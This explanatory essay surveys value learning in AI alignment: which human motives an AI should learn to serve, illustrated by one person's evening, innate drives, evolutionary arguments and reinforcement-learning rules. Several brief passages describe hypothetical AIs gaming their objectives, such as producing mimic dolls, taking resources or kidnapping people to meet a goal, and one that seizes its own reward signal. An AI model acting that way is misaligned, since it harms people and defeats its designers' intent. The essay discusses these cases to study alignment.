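# Which parts of human motivation an AI should learn to care about

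## What it would mean for an AI to learn what people want

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed list of goals. The evidence may be what people choose, how they rate the system's answers, what they say about themselves, or how they correct its mistakes. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, split the task into two steps, in which the system first learns human values and then acts in accordance with them. He added that no proposal had yet satisfactorily defined human values.

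The missing definition matters because "what people want" covers several things. People get hungry, fall into habits, acquire tastes and feel bound by what others expect of them. They also have opinions about their own desires, and would rather not have some of them. These motivations often conflict, and a system that learns from a person has to treat only some of them as her values.

### Why designers wanted machines to learn goals

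Designers turned to learning because hand-written goals tend to go wrong when a capable system pursues them. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, tasked with removing cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares also discussed a real proposal from 2001, in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to bring about as many of those emotions as possible. Soares pointed out that the easiest way to get a high count would be to make vast numbers of small animatronic dolls that mimic happiness. Hibbard later acknowledged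 the flaw.

Hibbard's goal counts happy-looking objects but ignores their size and moral worth, so a system that pursues it has no reason to protect either. Soares quoted a general version of this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, which may include something people care about. Adding restrictions doesn't solve the problem, because the system is still maximising the same count. If the designers require real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it uses the next easiest method they forgot to forbid.

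Soares suggested that an AI might learn what is valuable from examples of good and bad outcomes, much as computers learn to recognise cats. Writing a formal rule that picks out the cats in a video is difficult if not impossible, but programmers can train a system to recognise them from labelled examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, with a large enough model and the right training algorithm, designers can extract a user's intentions from data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell argued that asking people for a list would not work, because they cannot necessarily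 articulate what they value.

Most work on teaching an AI what people want uses two techniques, both based on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a signal that strengthens whatever thought or action came before it. Normally a programmer supplies the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, and the system finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on that function.

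### Ana's evening

Ana has promised to bring groceries to a friend who is ill. It is early evening, and she is tired and hungry. She craves cake and her phone. People in her circle expect one another to visit the sick, and she also wants to be a loyal friend. A software assistant handles her calendar, shopping and notifications, and it has to decide how to arrange the next few hours. It could book a taxi to the friend's flat, send the groceries by courier, put dinner first, silence the phone, or leave Ana alone on the sofa.

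Suppose the assistant has watched several evenings like this one, and each time Ana ate cake, scrolled and put off her errand. Two explanations fit everything the assistant saw. Ana may care more about cake and scrolling than about her friends, and be good at getting what she cares about. Or she may care more about her friends, but plan badly when she is tired.

*Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what AI safety researchers have written about human values, describes Stuart Armstrong's formal version of the difficulty. Armstrong described a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where the reward function *R* is what the person is after and the planner *p* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns *R* into action. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). A different pair can produce exactly the same behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = *p′*(*R′*), and then the behaviour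 gives no ground for choosing between them. To choose, the observer needs what Armstrong called a normative assumption, which is a judgement, not supplied by the data, about which part of a person's behaviour or mind counts as what they value. Armstrong suggested treating feelings of regret as evidence about the true reward. If Ana feels bad the next morning, that is evidence against the first explanation. Turchin and Denkenberger replied with an imaginary patient who regrets every choice she makes, so her regret carries no information about her preferences.

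A designer who makes no conscious choice here still makes an assumption. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act effectively to get what they want. Sotala described an experiment in which this assumption fails. Children see two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the treats from the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who assumed they were acting effectively would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

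So the assistant has to decide what to count, and Ana's evening includes six candidates. The simplest is an innate drive, a motive that the body and brain produce without learning, such as hunger, fear or care for the young. Her hunger and her need for rest are innate drives. Reaching for the phone looks more like a habit, an action that a person repeats because it was rewarded before, whether or not she still wants the result. The reward signal is distinct from whatever triggers it. A message from someone she likes may have triggered the signal in Ana's brain, and the signal made her more likely to pick up the phone again. Her craving for cake combines a drive with learning, since hunger makes her want to eat and experience has attached that urge to cake.

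Ana's friendship is a learned value, something a person has come to care about for its own sake through experience, language and other people. She was not born caring about this friend or about loyalty. The expectation that people visit the sick is a norm, a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. This norm is not quite the same as her promise, because a courier could deliver the groceries without anyone visiting.

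The last two candidates depend on what Ana thinks, or would think, about her own wants. An endorsed desire is one that a person, on reflection, wants to have and act on. Her wish to be a loyal friend probably qualifies, and the pull of the phone may not. An idealised preference is what she would want if she were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to reflect. It may differ from what she wants tonight, when she is tired and may not know how ill her friend is. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would aim an AI at what people would want under such conditions.

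A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, not from what she says. Any of the six candidates can show up in Ana's choices, and an observer can't tell from the choices alone which one was at work. The software on her phone already tracks her in roughly this way. She may pick up the phone because she is lonely, but the software records minutes of use. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) traces how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics" in a recommender system, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue in the market.

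Whichever candidate the assistant counts, having a human motive differs from caring about a person who has it. An assistant with Ana's hunger would want food. An assistant that cared about Ana would treat her hunger as a fact about her and want her to be fed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that a robot can learn from someone's behaviour in the morning that she wants coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper models the relation as a two-player game in which the human knows her reward function, the robot does not, and the robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward. Knowing about a motive requires neither having it nor caring about the person who has it. As Soares observed, people understand that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure only for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

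### How far the field has agreed on a target

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things an AI could align with. It could follow a person's instructions literally, or do what she intends by them. It could serve the preferences her behaviour reveals, or those she would have if she were rational and informed. It could promote her interests, meaning what is objectively best for her. Or it could act on values, doing what it morally ought to do as an individual or society defines that. If Ana says "cancel everything tonight", an assistant that follows instructions cancels her grocery delivery too, while one that follows intentions has to work out whether she meant to include it.

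Gabriel's list overlaps only in part with the six candidates in Ana's evening, because he was sorting aims for a machine and the candidates are parts of a person. Revealed and informed preferences have counterparts in both. Drives and habits are not on Gabriel's list, and a machine would learn about them mainly through the behaviour they cause. Interests are not motives, since something can be good for Ana without her wanting it. Gabriel did not think observing people could settle which aim to choose, because their actual choices can be mistaken. He looked instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

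Turchin and Denkenberger compared the theories of human values that 22 AI safety researchers had proposed by the beginning of 2019. They arranged the theories along two axes. The first is how complex a description of human values has to be. The simplest theories describe two drives, survival and reproduction, or a single desire for pleasure, while the most complex describe values as a matrix of associations between all of a person's concepts and rewards. The second axis runs from behaviourist theories, in which values appear only in what people do, such as choosing or approving, to internalist ones, in which values exist inside the brain whether or not anyone can extract them. They also sorted the theories by whether they would apply to any possible mind or draw on facts about human minds.

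The second axis makes a practical difference. Paul Christiano's "approval-directed" agent takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. This replaces the overseer's values with something easier to measure. Gordon Worley, near the opposite pole, held that values arise from conscious experience and always have a part that behaviour does not reveal, perhaps not even to the person herself. Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots took a middle position. They separated liking, wanting and approving, and proposed an outward sign for each: facial expressions, body language or questionnaires for liking; choices for wanting; and a person's own statements for approving. Ana could easily want the phone without liking it much or approving of it, and the assistant would then draw a different conclusion from each sign.

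Several of the theories in the review are internally consistent and supported by evidence, yet contradict each other. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that consistency and evidence are not enough to identify the correct theory, and that the field needs a theory about theories of value. (Turchin has argued elsewhere that human values do not exist.) Their sample is limited to people who call themselves AI safety researchers and believe that superintelligent AI is possible and dangerous, and much of the material is blog posts. Some of the contradictions may be partly a matter of wording, since a theory of what motivates people and a theory of what a machine should serve could both be true.

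A more recent survey, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), covers research much closer to the systems that companies sell. It began with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two of the survey's authors read each paper using a common questionnaire. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, although 90% treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. The survey also found that 87% use utility maximisation, meaning they represent what people want as a single score and try to make it as high as possible, and that 91% name no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

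These figures may be skewed because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to talk about preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer on whether a paper defines value 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its own table average about 70%. The 79% is therefore a rough number, though it would have to be far off for most of the papers to have defined their subject. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also found that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

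According to the IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most AI systems in large-scale use are built on the assumption that a system that behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values. Critics call the wider position preferentism. Smart and colleagues describe it as the view that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data makes it safe.

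Russell explained in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he means "value" in the technical sense, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and that talking about preferences avoids confusion with the values people consult in moral dilemmas. Even with the terms clear, the assistant still has to decide whether to serve the preference Ana shows at the cake tin or the one she would state if it asked her.

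Others think the definition can wait. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who assume that nobody has to solve the philosophical questions about human values before making a superhuman AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The assumption is reasonable for that limited aim. None of the six candidates in Ana's evening supports a world full of animatronic dolls, so a designer who only wants to rule out such a world doesn't have to choose among them. But an assistant deciding between the taxi and the sofa does have to choose, because the candidates may lead to different decisions.

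## Innate drives

Of Ana's motives this evening, hunger is the one she most clearly shares with other people, and with dogs and rats. An innate drive like hunger differs from an acquired taste, such as hers for cake, and from a plan, which a person follows because she expects it to bring her something else. Ana would drop her plan to take a taxi, for example, if a neighbour offered her a lift.

Biologists usually call a motive innate when it develops in nearly every member of a species without specific training. The case is stronger when they can also find the brain circuits that produce it. An innate drive doesn't have to be present at birth. Sexual desire, for example, develops years later. Some of a drive's objects are also learned. A baby feels fear without being taught, but a child learns which dogs to be afraid of.

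### Seven systems in the mammalian brain

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent much of his career looking for those circuits. He founded affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions, and wrote the names of his systems in capitals so that readers would not confuse them with the everyday words. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, summarise the list from a book he wrote with Lucy Biven:

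| System | What it moves an animal to do | Main brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore, and search for food, safety or shelter | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Attack a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Freeze at first, then flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey |
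| LUST | Court and mate | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Look after offspring and other loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Seek company, after separation or loss | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Romp with others, taking turns at the dominant role | Midline thalamus (location less certain) |

SEEKING also serves the other six. A mother who goes looking for food for her young is using SEEKING on behalf of CARE.

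Much of the evidence comes from electrically stimulating animals' brains. A weak current at the right site below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes an animal attack, freeze or search, and similar sites produce similar behaviour across mammals. Animals will press a lever to turn on stimulation of the SEEKING system and to turn off stimulation of the FEAR system, so the current does more than move their muscles. Panksepp and his colleagues also removed the cortex from newborn rats, and the rats still grew up to play.

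Panksepp concluded that these lower brain regions generate feelings as well as behaviour. Joseph LeDoux, who mapped much of the brain's response to threats, held instead that the circuits control defensive behaviour and that conscious fear depends on the cortex. If LeDoux is right, activity in a FEAR circuit might be poor evidence that someone is afraid, which matters to a designer who wants an AI to care about how people feel.

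The number seven depends on what Panksepp chose to count. Hunger and thirst are missing from the table because he classed them as bodily feelings rather than emotions, although both set off SEEKING. He also left out disgust, which he classed as a sensory reaction. Judith Toronchuk and George Ellis argued that disgust should be an eighth system, but Panksepp disagreed. A designer who wanted a complete list of human drives would therefore need the seven and several others, including hunger.

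### Mammalian values as a starting assumption

Sarma and Hay proposed that an AI should begin its study of human values from Panksepp's systems. They accept Russell's plan for a machine that learns by watching people, but such a machine needs some initial idea of what it is looking for. In Bayesian terms, the probability that a person has the reward function *R*, given what she did, is proportional to

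P(behaviour | *R*) × P(*R*)

The first factor measures how well *R* explains her behaviour. The prior, P(*R*), is how plausible *R* was before anyone watched her. With a better prior the machine needs fewer examples, which is safer if it can do damage while it learns.

To find that prior, Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They include only the mammalian values in the prior. Mammals differ more in the cortex than in the older regions beneath it, so Sarma and Hay expect the common core to be much simpler than the variety of human societies would suggest. They imagine the machine working through digitised literature, film and news, and refining the prior until it reflects the finer points of human life.

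The AI's intelligence replaces human cognition, and cultural values may or may not then reappear. A family that escapes a war zone can drop the rules it lived by there, and Sarma and Hay think some human norms might disappear in the same way once an AI had solved the shortages that caused them.

Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between people will turn out to be shallow. For example, two friends choosing a restaurant may disagree because one wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first likes spice and the second likes noodles, a Thai restaurant can satisfy both. They suggest that conflicts between cultures may often have this structure, with compatible values underneath incompatible demands. But liking spice and liking noodles are both tastes, and the drive the friends share is hunger, which any of the three restaurants would have satisfied.

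A mammalian prior helps with simple mistakes, like those of the children who pointed at the wrong tray of treats. A learner that assumes children want food, as other mammals do, will assign a low probability to their preferring fewer treats and will search for a flaw in their planning. Ana's case is harder because hunger is a motive for the cake and CARE may be a motive for the visit, so the prior makes both explanations of her behaviour plausible without ranking them.

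Sarma and Hay's example of a household robot that cooks the family cat because it is nutritious shows the same limit. If the robot had started with CARE among its assumptions, it would at least have considered that the family might be attached to the cat. But Sarma and Hay point out that some farm animals are both companions and food. People distinguish between the two by custom, which the robot would still have to learn.

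It is also unclear why the starting point should be mammals. In a later paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) note that insects share many chemical systems of motivation with vertebrates, and that all vertebrates have basal ganglia, structures that help coordinate movement. This evidence would support a broader starting point. Apes would be a more informative one, because they are closer to humans and form alliances and rivalries that rats do not. Assumptions based on a broad class are safer but less informative about people, and the neuroscience does not determine the right trade-off.

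The 2018 paper moves partway towards the narrower choice by offering an alternative division of human values. This division adds a middle layer of reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as those behind family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving. The paper presents this as only one possible division and adds that curiosity and skill acquisition may belong with the mammalian systems.

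Sarma and colleagues regard unreliable research as a key obstacle, since many findings in biology and psychology have failed to replicate. They started a project to collect studies that should be replicated before anyone builds on them. An AI can correct a poor prior with enough observation, but it would need many observations to overturn a confident mistake about human nature.

A learner could also look for drives more directly. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list a proposal to infer the brain's reward functions by combining inverse reinforcement learning with neural network models and comparisons between species. They warn that copying the human brain would also copy its weaknesses, including favouritism towards family and political allies, and recommend selecting its useful properties instead. RAGE shows why selection is necessary. A machine needs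 to know that people get angry, but its designer has to decide whether an angry person's wish to hurt someone is among the values it should serve, because a map of the brain's circuits can't determine that.

### Human values as evolved adaptations

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) defined human values more widely, as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans, as social animals, prefer. These include liking flowers, seashores, mild temperatures, fairness and honesty. Some of the adaptations serve a person and her relatives, such as the desire to take all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that allow people to live together, such as the sense that the money isn't hers to take.

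Dearnaley expects these adaptations to yield only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Almost everyone's moral intuitions rank human survival above human extinction, but they provide little or no basis for ranking different geographies of Jupiter's moons. An AI's utility function *U* is compatible with the ordering if *U*(*A*) is greater than *U*(*B*) whenever human intuitions clearly rank *A* above *B*. Many different functions meet this condition, so societies can balance individual freedom against group cohesion in different ways without any of them being wrong about human values.

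The proposal's main attraction is what Dearnaley calls a "theory of errors", an account of when and why people go wrong about what they value. Evolution fitted human motives to the lives of hunter-gatherers in Africa during the middle Stone Age, and since then people have changed their surroundings much faster than selection could change their motives. Evolutionary psychologists call this poor fit "mismatch". A strong liking for sugar and fat suited people who seldom found much of either, but it now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. On this account, a learner should trust a drive less the further present conditions are from the ones that shaped it. Ana's craving for cake would carry less weight than her wish for company when she is lonely.

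This has an advantage over only watching what Ana chooses, because it predicts where her choices will mislead. But mismatch only shows that a drive no longer serves survival and reproduction as it once did. Few would say that people who use contraception are mistaken about what they value. Ana's craving for cake counts as a mistake because she also wants to stay healthy. Dearnaley similarly notes that people like sugar and fat but also don't want to die.

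Dearnaley raises the difficulty by imagining what an AI would ask next. Should it respect the maladaptive values people have, or the ones they would have if evolution had caught up with modern life, or should it invent better weight-loss drugs? He grants that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. For serious cases he falls back on something like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, and so relies on an idealised preference.

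A reader of Dearnaley's post objected that evolved morality is tribal and that concern for all of humanity came late in history. Dearnaley argues that fairness covers every member of a society, and that global trade makes everyone a member of the same society. This extension is reasonable, but global trade is recent, and the conclusion does not come from evolution. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are easier to propose than to test. His definition gives the learner a subject to investigate, but most of the investigation has not been done yet.

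### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting something and liking it can separate, although people usually talk about them as nearly the same and a learner might treat them that way too. He measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. When he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves but still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, animals with raised dopamine activity worked harder for sweet food without showing any more pleasure in eating it.

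In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge showed how quickly a drive can change what an animal wants. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies salt-deprived, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they could learn that the salt now tasted pleasant.

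A learner that had recorded every earlier encounter would have predicted the opposite of what the rats did. To predict correctly, it would have needed to know that rats have a drive for salt and that these rats' bodies were short of it. This is good evidence for including innate drives in any model of what people want, because past choices can suddenly stop predicting behavior when the body's needs change.

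The same research makes it harder to treat a drive as a value. Wanting and liking are both innate, but they can diverge, as they may when Ana picks up her phone. A designer who counts drives as values then has to choose between them, and Berridge's findings give no reason to prefer either one.

### Stimulating the reward signal

If a designer decides that the reward signal shared by hunger, play and affection is what ultimately matters, an AI could give people what they value by stimulating their brains. James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a pulse of current to certain parts of the brain. In later experiments by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, some rats that had only a short time each day to press for food or for stimulation chose stimulation and starved. Researchers use the term "wireheading" for deliberately triggering a reward signal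 without its usual cause.

Under this definition, a starving rat would count as a success if its electrode kept firing, though the rat may not even be happy. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that a current that made rats eat eagerly did not make them like the food more, and sometimes produced more signs of disgust. The electrode may therefore have created intense wanting with little pleasure, so anyone who justifies wireheading by the pleasure it gives would need separate evidence of that pleasure.

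Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe an AI that takes control of its own reward signal and maximises it, neglecting the goal the signal stood for. They treat this as an extreme case of a more general temptation to swap one's values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

The natural fix is to define each drive by its object, so that hunger is for food and PANIC/GRIEF is for the company of others. This rules out the electrode, because it supplies no food. But the designer must still decide what the object is. An artificially sweetened dessert may satisfy Ana's craving without nourishing her. Whether it provides the object of her hunger depends on whether the designer takes that object to be the taste she wanted, the energy her body lacked, or the survival that hunger evolved to promote.

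### Do infants prefer helpers?

A list of drives like Panksepp's would be more useful to a value learner if it also included a recognisably moral one. For some years developmental psychologists seemed to have found one. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet show in which a climber failed to get up a hill, and then a helper pushed it up or a hinderer pushed it down. When the babies were allowed to reach for the helper or the hinderer, most of the six-month-olds and most of the ten-month-olds chose the helper. They could not yet talk and had not been taught morality, so the result suggested that a preference for those who help might be innate.

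Critics replied that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill, and that babies might like whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that babies favoured the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, as if trying to reach it. Her reply answered the objection about bouncing, but other laboratories were having trouble reproducing the original effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated films and took detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

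*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the largest test, run by ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers fixed their methods in advance, tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The social group saw the hill scene with a climber. A control group saw the characters push an inanimate object up or down, to check whether babies simply like upward movement. In the results as first published (the journal issued a correction in 2025), 49.34% of the social group chose the helper, and 55.85% of the control group chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

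The collaboration concluded that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. A 2026 study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, leaves open the possibility that it develops later. Infants in that study looked longer at helpers in a scene involving a ball. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But looking longer at a helper is weaker evidence of a preference than reaching for one. Eleven-month-olds have also been helped by others for almost a year, so even a solid result at that age could reflect learning.

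None of this counts against CARE, which concerns an animal's own young and loved ones, because the infant studies were about judging strangers by how they treat other strangers. A designer who assumed that all humans are born with that judgement would be relying on a finding that a careful test on hundreds of infants failed to reproduce.

### Whether evolution discredits our values

Even a drive that everyone shares might be a poor guide to what is good. Imagine learning that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Dale and Saad use this example, which they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, to introduce evolutionary debunking arguments. In its simplest form the argument runs:

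1. Natural selection significantly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track truths about what is good or right.
3. Therefore our values are unjustified.

The first premise is easy to accept for drives. Parents who cared for their young left more descendants than parents who did not, so CARE spread. Extending the premise to moral beliefs takes more argument. Joyce traces these beliefs to an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people cooperate, and concludes that we can explain why people hold them without supposing that any of them is true.

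Sharon Street, another philosopher, defends the second premise. Selection favors whatever increases reproduction, and she sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have done so. It would therefore be an enormous coincidence if our values matched those truths. If the argument is sound, caring for children may still really be good, but the strength of our feeling that it is good would not be evidence for this.

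Street and Joyce argue against moral realism. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines realism as the view that moral language is literal, that moral claims express beliefs, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on minds or language. Some realists reply that the debunking argument proves too much, since it would also discredit many other beliefs that evolution influenced. Another reply is that an argument that would overturn so many of our beliefs is more likely to contain an error than to be right.

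David Enoch offers a more specific defence. If survival is generally good, and selection made us value things that promote survival, then our values will roughly match the truth even though selection didn't favour them for being true. This explains the match without coincidence, but Enoch has to assume that survival is good, and a debunker will ask how he knows. The realist can answer that every defence of a belief starts from some assumption, including a defence of our eyesight. I doubt either side can persuade the other, because they disagree about whether a value may be used in its own defence.

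Street's own response is constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, a different evolutionary history would have produced different attitudes and therefore different moral facts, so the evolutionary origin of our attitudes doesn't show that our moral beliefs are wrong. Different customs likewise produce different rules of etiquette, and the history of those customs doesn't show that we are wrong about the rules.

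Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism fully protects our values. Constructivism is a claim about morality, and evolution may have influenced our opinion of it too. Individual values are also still vulnerable. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might, on fully informed reflection, give up that belief once she learned how it evolved. Her belief would then be false by the constructivist's standard.

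Philosophers have also used narrower debunking arguments against particular values, such as retribution, selfishness, and ranking humans above other animals. These arguments are more plausible than the sweeping version and more useful to a designer, since they could help separate drives that deserve weight from drives that do not. But Dale and Saad warn that a machine might apply them too widely. An AI that learned to discount prejudice against other species because it grew out of tribal feeling might go on to discount loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. It would then stop treating Ana's visit as important.

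An AI could change its values in response to such an argument whether or not the argument is sound. Hiding these arguments from it is unlikely to work, because a capable system could read about them or come up with them itself. Dale and Saad would rather the AI changed too little than too much, because people can correct an outdated value later but may not be able to undo a catastrophe. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when a majority, or all of its members, agree. An argument that persuades one member to abandon a value may not persuade the others, in which case the parliament would not act.

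One illustration uses three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One copy would argue as a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total welfare, another as a deontologist, who gives priority to duties and rights, and the third as a defender of common sense morality. The experimenter would give them invented evidence that we evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. They would pass the test if at least one of them voted against the killing.

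Three copies of one model may be more alike than their assigned opinions suggest, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than it looks. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' design and training data, and having them vote independently to prevent groupthink and collusion. They also assume that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting, which they admit is false in combat or on a motorway. It would be false, with less at stake, for Ana's friend, who gets no groceries while the members disagree.

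## Learned values and habits

Ana did not care about cake, her phone or her friend until she had some experience of them. Innate drives supply rewards, and people learn to associate those rewards with particular things in their lives. The same process can produce a friendship or a bad habit, and most designers would want an AI to give the friendship more weight.

### How things acquire value

Reinforcement learning has a simple rule for this. The learner stores a number, *V*, which estimates how rewarding an action will be. Each time it takes the action and receives a reward *r*, it updates the number:

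V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward exceeded or fell short of the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error the learner corrects in each update. This version of the rule covers a single step with an immediate reward.

Suppose Ana has a new phone, only one friend writes to her on it, and finding a message gives her a reward of 10. *V* starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time she picks up the phone, the error is 10, so *V* rises to 5. The next error is 5, which takes *V* to 7.5, and the one after that is 2.5, which takes it to 8.75. The errors shrink as *V* approaches 10, and once she fully expects the reward, she learns nothing more from it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal this kind of error.

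Then the friend falls ill and tells Ana that she is switching off her phone. Ana now knows that picking up her own phone is worthless, but *V* is still 8.75 because the rule changes it only after an experience. If she picks up the phone and finds nothing, *V* falls to about 4.4, and after two more disappointments to about 1.1. A planner that looks ahead would recalculate the value from Ana's knowledge that no message can arrive, so its estimate would drop to 0 before she touched the phone.

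Value also spreads backwards along a chain of events. A learner can treat the stored value of the next situation as a reward, so the buzz of a notification becomes attractive because it comes before a message. Sotala describes fear spreading in the same way. Someone who avoids the zoo because of the snakes may start to feel anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going.

The rule explains why Ana keeps reaching for a silent phone, but it doesn't yet explain a learned value, because *V* fades when the rewards stop. Ana may find visits to a sick friend dull for weeks, but her affection would not normally halve with each one. A theory of learned values has to explain what sustains them through such periods.

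### Reflexes, habits and plans

*The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) introduced AI safety researchers to the theory that three brain systems contribute to every choice. Muehlhauser took the theory from a book chapter by Dayan, one of the neuroscientists who made the dopamine proposal.

The Pavlovian system produces reflexes that make an animal approach pleasant things and withdraw from unpleasant ones, whether or not that helps. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger tested this with a food dish that moved away from chicks when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away, and the chicks kept chasing the food.

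The habit system, which researchers call "model-free", stores values like *V* and favours whatever worked before. It doesn't represent the outcome itself, so if a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, the stored value of pressing stays the same.

The planning system, or "model-based" system, uses a model of what leads to what. It can calculate the value of an action as

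Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where *P* is the probability of each outcome and *U* is how much that outcome is worth to the animal now. Once the rat learns about the poison, *U*(cheese) falls and so does the value of pressing the lever.

Planning is flexible but takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, looking five steps ahead means considering 100,000 sequences, while a habit only requires looking up a stored value. For this reason, Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, argue that both systems use rational algorithms to find the best action, and reject the picture of a sensible planner struggling with an irrational habit. A stored value is usually a good guide as long as circumstances stay the same, as Ana's would have been before her friend fell ill.

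The systems are less separate than this description suggests. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) applies the distinction between stored and calculated values to Pavlovian responses too. The salt-deprived rats show why, since running to the lever was a Pavlovian response, yet they had revised the lever's value without any new experience. A learner can also use an intermediate strategy, storing predictions about which situations will follow an action and calculating the action's value from them. It then adapts at once when a reward changes but slowly when the route to the reward changes.

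### The two-step task

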